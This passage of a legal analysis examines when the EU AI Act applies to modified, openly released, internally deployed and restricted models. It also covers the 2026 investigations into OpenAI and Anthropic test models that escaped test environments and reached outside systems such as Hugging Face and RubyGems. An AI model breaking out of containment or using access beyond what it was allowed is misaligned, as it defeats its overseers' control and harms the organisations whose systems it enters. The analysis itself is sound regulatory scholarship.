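The answer can change if the original developer doesn't disclose its figures. When the modifier neither knows the original computation nor can estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^23 operations, the level at which it normally considers a model general-purpose. This lowers the threshold to about 3.3 × 10^22, and the same Danish company is now over it. If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25. Publishing the weights reveals the number of parameters but not the number of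 training tokens, so this could happen with open models, and small customers would become responsible because the developer didn't disclose its figures.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties for such models.

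The compute measure is least reliable for changes that affect safety. Removing a model's trained refusals can take far less than a third of the compute used to train the original model, yet it may change the risk more than lengthy training on legal texts. The Commission's underlying test, a significant change in systemic risk, could still cover this, since the one-third figure is only indicative. But a developer who looked only at the figure would conclude that it had no duties. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the one-third criterion.

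### Whether each download is a new placing

The goods rules apply to individual items rather than types, so software developers disagree about what counts as the item when people download a program. They argued about this on the Eclipse Foundation's mailing list in October 2025, in connection with the Cyber Resilience Act.

In *Placing software on the market*, the consultant Tobie Langel treated each download as a separate product, like each machine in a shipment of 300 washing machines. He admitted that this is "quite weird for software", but argued that each new purchase is a new placing on the market. He also pointed to the rule that manufacturers must keep documentation for ten years after placing a product on the market. If all copies of a version counted as one product, a company that sold it for twelve years would not need documentation for the last two.

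Steffen Zimmermann of VDMA, the German engineering association, argued that the version is the product, so the first download places it on the market and later downloads only make it available. He also objected that the other reading erases the distinction between the two terms. This is largely true for software sold directly to its users, because every download would then both place the software on the market and make it available.

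The Commission first leaned towards Langel's view. OSADL, an association for open-source software in industry, reported in November 2025 that the Commission was following the Blue Guide's item-by-item approach. Under that approach, the new rules would cover any copy of an old program supplied after they began to apply. The guidance adopted in July 2026 instead matches Zimmermann's view. According to Orrick, later downloads of the same version are not new placings, although variants with different components, configurations or functions count as distinct products.

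For AI models, the Commission's reference to the *first* upload leads to the same result as Zimmermann's reading. It also spares developers of free weights from tracking thousands of placing dates, which they could hardly do because they often don't know who downloads the weights. The two sets of guidance still differ on variants. Developers often publish a base model together with a chat version and several compressed ones. The Cyber Resilience Act guidance might treat these as separate products, but under the AI guidelines they are one model if they come from the same pre-training run.

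Langel's point about documentation still has some merit. Under Article 54, an authorised representative must keep the technical documentation available for ten years after the model is placed on the market. If the model has a single date of placing on the market, those ten years can end while people are still downloading the weights.

### Recall after copies have spread

Since August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to ask a provider to recall a model. A provider of open weights can delete its own upload and ask repositories to remove other copies, but it can't delete files on private computers or file-sharing networks.

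*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that open release makes the Act's tools ineffective against foreign developers. Its main example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, and authorities in 13 jurisdictions opened investigations, but the weights remained available on Hugging Face. The paper concludes that an authorised representative is of little use when copies of a model spread without one.

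The example shows that banning an app doesn't remove a model. It is weaker evidence about the AI Act, because Italy acted under data protection law, months before the duties for general-purpose models began. The requirement to appoint a representative might not have applied to R1 anyway. DeepSeek published it under the permissive MIT licence, and reported that its base model had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same six-operations estimate, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek could probably have claimed the open-source exemption, unless the model met the capability test in some other way or the Commission designated it.

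A better defence of the Act is that its most useful duties apply before release. Training a model with more than 10^25 operations takes a large computing cluster and a lot of money, so an identifiable company is normally responsible. That company must notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its risks before anyone can copy the files, and the Commission can fine it for failing to do so even if the copies can't be recovered. CEPS itself accepts that the Act already covers foreign developers legally. This defence works well for companies with customers or assets in the Union, but poorly for a company with neither, which may publish its weights and ignore the Commission's letters without losing anything.

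CEPS therefore proposes placing duties on the repositories, since most users get the files there. These duties would probably need new legislation, because the Commission reads the Act to mean that a host is not the provider of the models it stores. Repositories already have to handle notices of illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but it is unclear whether a model counts as illegal content just because its developer never wrote the documentation.

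## Models kept in-house or given to selected partners

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, uses the term "internal deployment" for making a model or system available only within the company that developed it (*Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act*, 2025). Pistillo, who works there, notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Some models never leave the company, and others go only to a few selected partners.

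Whether the AI Act covers an unreleased model is a separate question from whether, once the Act covers a model, the provider's duties extend back to when it was building and testing the model. A toy maker, for example, must assess a toy's safety before selling it, but has no duty to assess it if it never sells the toy.

### Exceptions for own use, research and testing

Under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer doesn't place a product on the market by making it for its own use, unless the law on that product covers own use. Handing over pre-production units for testing doesn't count either, if the product is still at the manufacturing stage. Under these rules alone, a model that only its developer uses would be outside the AI Act, because the Act expressly covers own use only for AI systems.

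Article 2(8) of the Act also excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before it is on the market or in service. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping from the definition of a general-purpose model until their developer places them on the market. Both exceptions end once a model is placed on the market, so they don't determine whether internal use counts as placing. Pistillo adds that Article 2(8) covers only work done *on* a model. It covers engineers who are testing a coding model, but not engineers who use the finished model to write the company's software.

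The exemption for scientific research in Article 2(6) has no such end point. It applies to systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Under Recital 25, by contrast, "product-oriented" research is exempt only until the result is placed on the market or put into service. The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and product research as work to develop a product or scale up its production.

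By analogy, a model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour would be scientific, while a model that improves a company's training process would be product-oriented. Pistillo concedes that scale is a doubtful test, since the Large Hadron Collider is scientific despite its size. The word "sole" is probably a more useful test than the analogy. If a company's best model writes code, answers legal questions and runs experiments, research is not its only purpose.

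### The Commission's reading of recital 97

Under Recital 97, the duties for models also should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons. In paragraph 53 of its guidelines, the European Commission lists as an example of placing on the market the use of a model for internal processes that *are* essential for a product or service to third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the Union.

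This doesn't follow logically, just as a sign saying that children under six travel free doesn't establish that everyone else must pay. Lawyers do often infer a rule from an exception, because there is no point in exempting people from a duty they never had. That reasoning would help the Commission if the exemption had no other function, but it also limits the preceding sentence of the recital. That sentence treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service, including for in-house use. Without the exemption, a company whose staff used its own model only to draft internal memos would have all the duties of a model provider.

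The recital's next sentence is stronger support for the Commission, since it provides that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The exemption for minor internal uses therefore seems not to apply to these models. But the word "relevant" leaves open which obligations apply and from when, and a recital can't create a duty that the articles do not contain.

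The Commission's example and the recital's rule also differ in geographic scope. A company puts a system into service for its own use only if it uses the system *in the Union*, but the Commission's example seems to have no such limit where the process is essential for a product or service. The table applies both tests to a hypothetical unreleased model with no systemic risk.

| What staff do with the model | Where | Recital 97, through a system put into service | The Commission's example |
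|---|---|---|---|
| Draft internal memos | Dublin | Exempt | Not covered |
| Rank job applicants | Dublin | Covered | Covered |
| Plan deliveries for a service sold in the Union | California | Not covered | Probably covered |
| Design the company's next model | California | Not covered | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because neither text defines "essential". A company that relies on a model for most of its engineering might be unable to produce its next product without the model, but no customer is receiving that product yet.

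In at least one case, *Veedfald* (2001), the Court of Justice held that a product made in-house had been put into circulation. A Danish hospital ruined a donor kidney by flushing it with a defective fluid made by another hospital with the same owner. The owner argued that it had never put the fluid into circulation, but the Court disagreed because the hospital had used the fluid to treat a patient. The case concerned an older liability directive that uses the term "put into circulation" rather than "placing on the market", so it is only an analogy, but it gives some support to the Commission's emphasis on services to third parties.

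### Arguments for and against covering internal use

Pistillo's simplest argument is that the Act covers supply of a system "for own use in the Union", and its definition of an AI system doesn't require outside users. On this reading, a developer puts a system into service if its engineers in Dublin use its internal coding assistant. He also relies on Article 2(1)(b), which covers deployers located in the Union, and Article 2(1)(c), which covers providers and deployers elsewhere if people use the system's output in the Union. Article 2(1)(c) would apply, for example, if the company's European staff used research results that an internal system produced in America.

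These provisions trigger the rules on *systems*, which are fairly light unless the use is high-risk. They don't make the developer a provider of the *model*, because that requires placing the model on the market.

Pistillo therefore considers whether internal use can itself be placing on the market. Making a model available to one's own staff is arguably supply for use in a business context. He cites the EU's 2023 regulation on deforestation, which defines commercial activity to include use in a trader's own business. That example could equally count against this reading, because the legislature expressly included own use there but not in the AI Act. Pistillo also doubts the reading because it strains the natural meaning of the words and removes most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The Act also refers to use "on the Union market" for placing on the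 market and "in the Union" for putting into service.

Pistillo finds an argument based on AI systems more persuasive. A model needs an interface, tools and permissions to be useful to staff, and these make it part of a system. When staff in the Union start using that system, the developer puts it into service and, under recital 97, also places the model on the market. Pistillo adds that excluding internal general-purpose models would be perverse, because the Act would cover in-house tools built on weaker models but not those built on the strongest. He overstates the problem somewhat, since the Act could still cover the in-house system even if it did not cover the model inside it.

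The last step is the weakest because it depends on a recital, so the words of Article 3(10) must themselves be able to cover a tool that nobody outside the company uses. Under the Blue Guide, they cannot, because supply requires at least two persons. The best reply is that Article 3(11) describes own use as a form of "supply", so under the Act a company can apparently supply something to itself.

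The drafting history supports the narrower view. Parliament's text included a "putting into service" trigger for models, which the negotiators left out. It would be odd if a recital restored most of what they dropped.

*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026, in Lawfare) takes the broader view, warning companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act because it stays in-house. Andrš considers the question especially important for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create new versions of themselves without human help, because this often happens inside the developer. This is a good reason for a legislature to cover internal use, but it doesn't show that the EU has done so. Under the current text, the case for coverage is reasonable if staff in the Union use the model for important work, and weak if all use is outside it.

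### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software, to selected organisations instead of the public. An article from GGI, an alliance of professional firms, compares this with measures suggested in guidance on systemic risk, such as staged access, vetted users and keeping the weights private. Restricting access doesn't determine whether the model has been placed on the market, though it may well be a sensible way to reduce risk.

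A model can be placed on the market even if it has only one customer. Under the Blue Guide, an agreement between two parties is enough, and the Commission counts copying a model onto a single customer's infrastructure as placing it on the market. The exception for testing pre-production units probably doesn't apply to Mythos, despite the word "Preview" in its name, because Anthropic's partners were using the model to look for flaws in their own software, which is ordinary use rather than a trial of an unfinished product. If Anthropic gave even one organisation access in the Union as part of its business, it placed Mythos on the Union market at that point.

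If all the partners were outside the Union, whether Anthropic placed the model on the Union market depends on what they did with it. If an American partner built a code scanner on Mythos and its engineers in Ireland used it, the partner would have put a system into service in the Union. Under paragraphs 58 and 59 of the guidelines, Anthropic would then be the provider of a model on the Union market, unless it had clearly excluded use there. If the engineers instead scanned the code in Texas and the partner sold the repaired program in the Union, only the result of the model's work would reach the Union, which isn't a supply of the model.

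The Commission told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers' duties on systemic risk run from the start of pre-training until the model is retired. This general position doesn't depend on how many people have access to the model. It applies to providers, however, and doesn't settle whether a company with no users in the Union counts as one.

The Commission could not yet enforce the rules on general-purpose models in April, but it has been able to since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents and information under Article 91, evaluate a model under Article 92, and ask a provider under Article 93 to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) says that the Commission can evaluate models before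 release. Evaluation and risk reduction would make sense for an unreleased model, but a provider cannot withdraw or recall a model that no customer has.

### Models that escaped during testing

In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing gained access to the systems of outside organisations.

The AI Office had only just gained its new powers when, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the subjects included security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the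 security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over the escapes. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Euronews did not report any finding that either company had broken the law.

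An anonymous Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official believed this had happened when OpenAI's model reached Hugging Face. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagreed. In his view, the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing, and it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service.

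The official's test is hard to find in the Act. The phrase "impact on the Union market" appears in the definition of systemic risk, which helps identify the models that carry heavier duties. Placing on the market requires supply in the course of a commercial activity, and a developer that fails to stop its model from breaking into a company's systems has not thereby supplied the model to that company. *Veedfald* supports this reading, because the Court accepted that the liability directive did not cover use of a product against its producer's intention, for example before manufacture was complete.

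According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. But the EU has a separate directive on containing genetically modified microbes, and doesn't use product law to treat a microbe's escape as a sale.

Article 2(8)'s exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but this limit gives the Commission little support. The Act defines such testing as temporary testing of an AI *system* for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check compliance. An accidental escape fits this definition poorly. Scannell has the better argument on whether the Act covers a wholly new model that has only ever been under test.

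### Whether duties reach back into development

Scannell's objection is weaker if the model was already on the market. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one pre-training run as a single model. If customers already use one version through an API, a more capable version that the provider is still testing internally is legally the same model, and the exclusion in Article 2(8) no longer applies to it.

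| Model that escapes during a test | Already on the Union market? |
|---|---|
| Newly pre-trained, and used only in tests | No |
| Newly pre-trained, but staff in the Union use it for important work | Arguably, under recital 97 |
| A further-trained version of a model that customers in the Union use | Yes, on the Commission's reading |

Andrš notes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" played the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. This finding doesn't settle which row applies, because a research model may share its pre-training run with a product. The Commission's reading can also help the provider, because a research version of a model first offered before 2 August 2025 would share that model's 2027 deadline. A court might not accept that a far more capable version is still the same model.

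Some of the Act's text suggests that duties for a new model begin before release. The duty to notify the Commission about a model above the compute threshold can arise before training starts, and the Act calls the company a "provider" at that point even though it has not yet placed the model on the market. Recital 114 also refers to measures along the model's entire lifecycle, and the Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show compliance, expressly includes development before release.

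This can be reconciled with Article 2(8) if the duties work as they do for toys. A developer that wants to sell a model must have assessed its risks during development, and the AI Office can enforce this duty once the model is on the market. If the developer abandons the model, the duties do not apply because the model is never placed on the market. Early notification does not fit this reading well, because it is useful only if the developer sends it before anyone knows whether the model will be released.

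Incident reporting is harder to fit into this scheme because it can't wait for release. Article 55(1)(c), reproduced in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act's definition of a serious incident also refers to a malfunction of an AI *system* that leads to harms such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property, so a break-in at a software company may not qualify. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, fills part of this gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories should report within five days.

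*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the July incident involving Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office about that incident but did not report an earlier one in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that the Act required a report. The Commission therefore seems to regard at least some incidents during testing as reportable, which is hard to reconcile with its official's assurance that it won't enforce in the testing phase.

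The legal scholar Gianmarco Gori told Soares that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers over a model that is still being tested. If the duty to report depends on the model being on the market, a company would have to report an escape involving a new version of a model it already sells, but might not have to report an identical escape involving a newly pre-trained model, which could be more dangerous.
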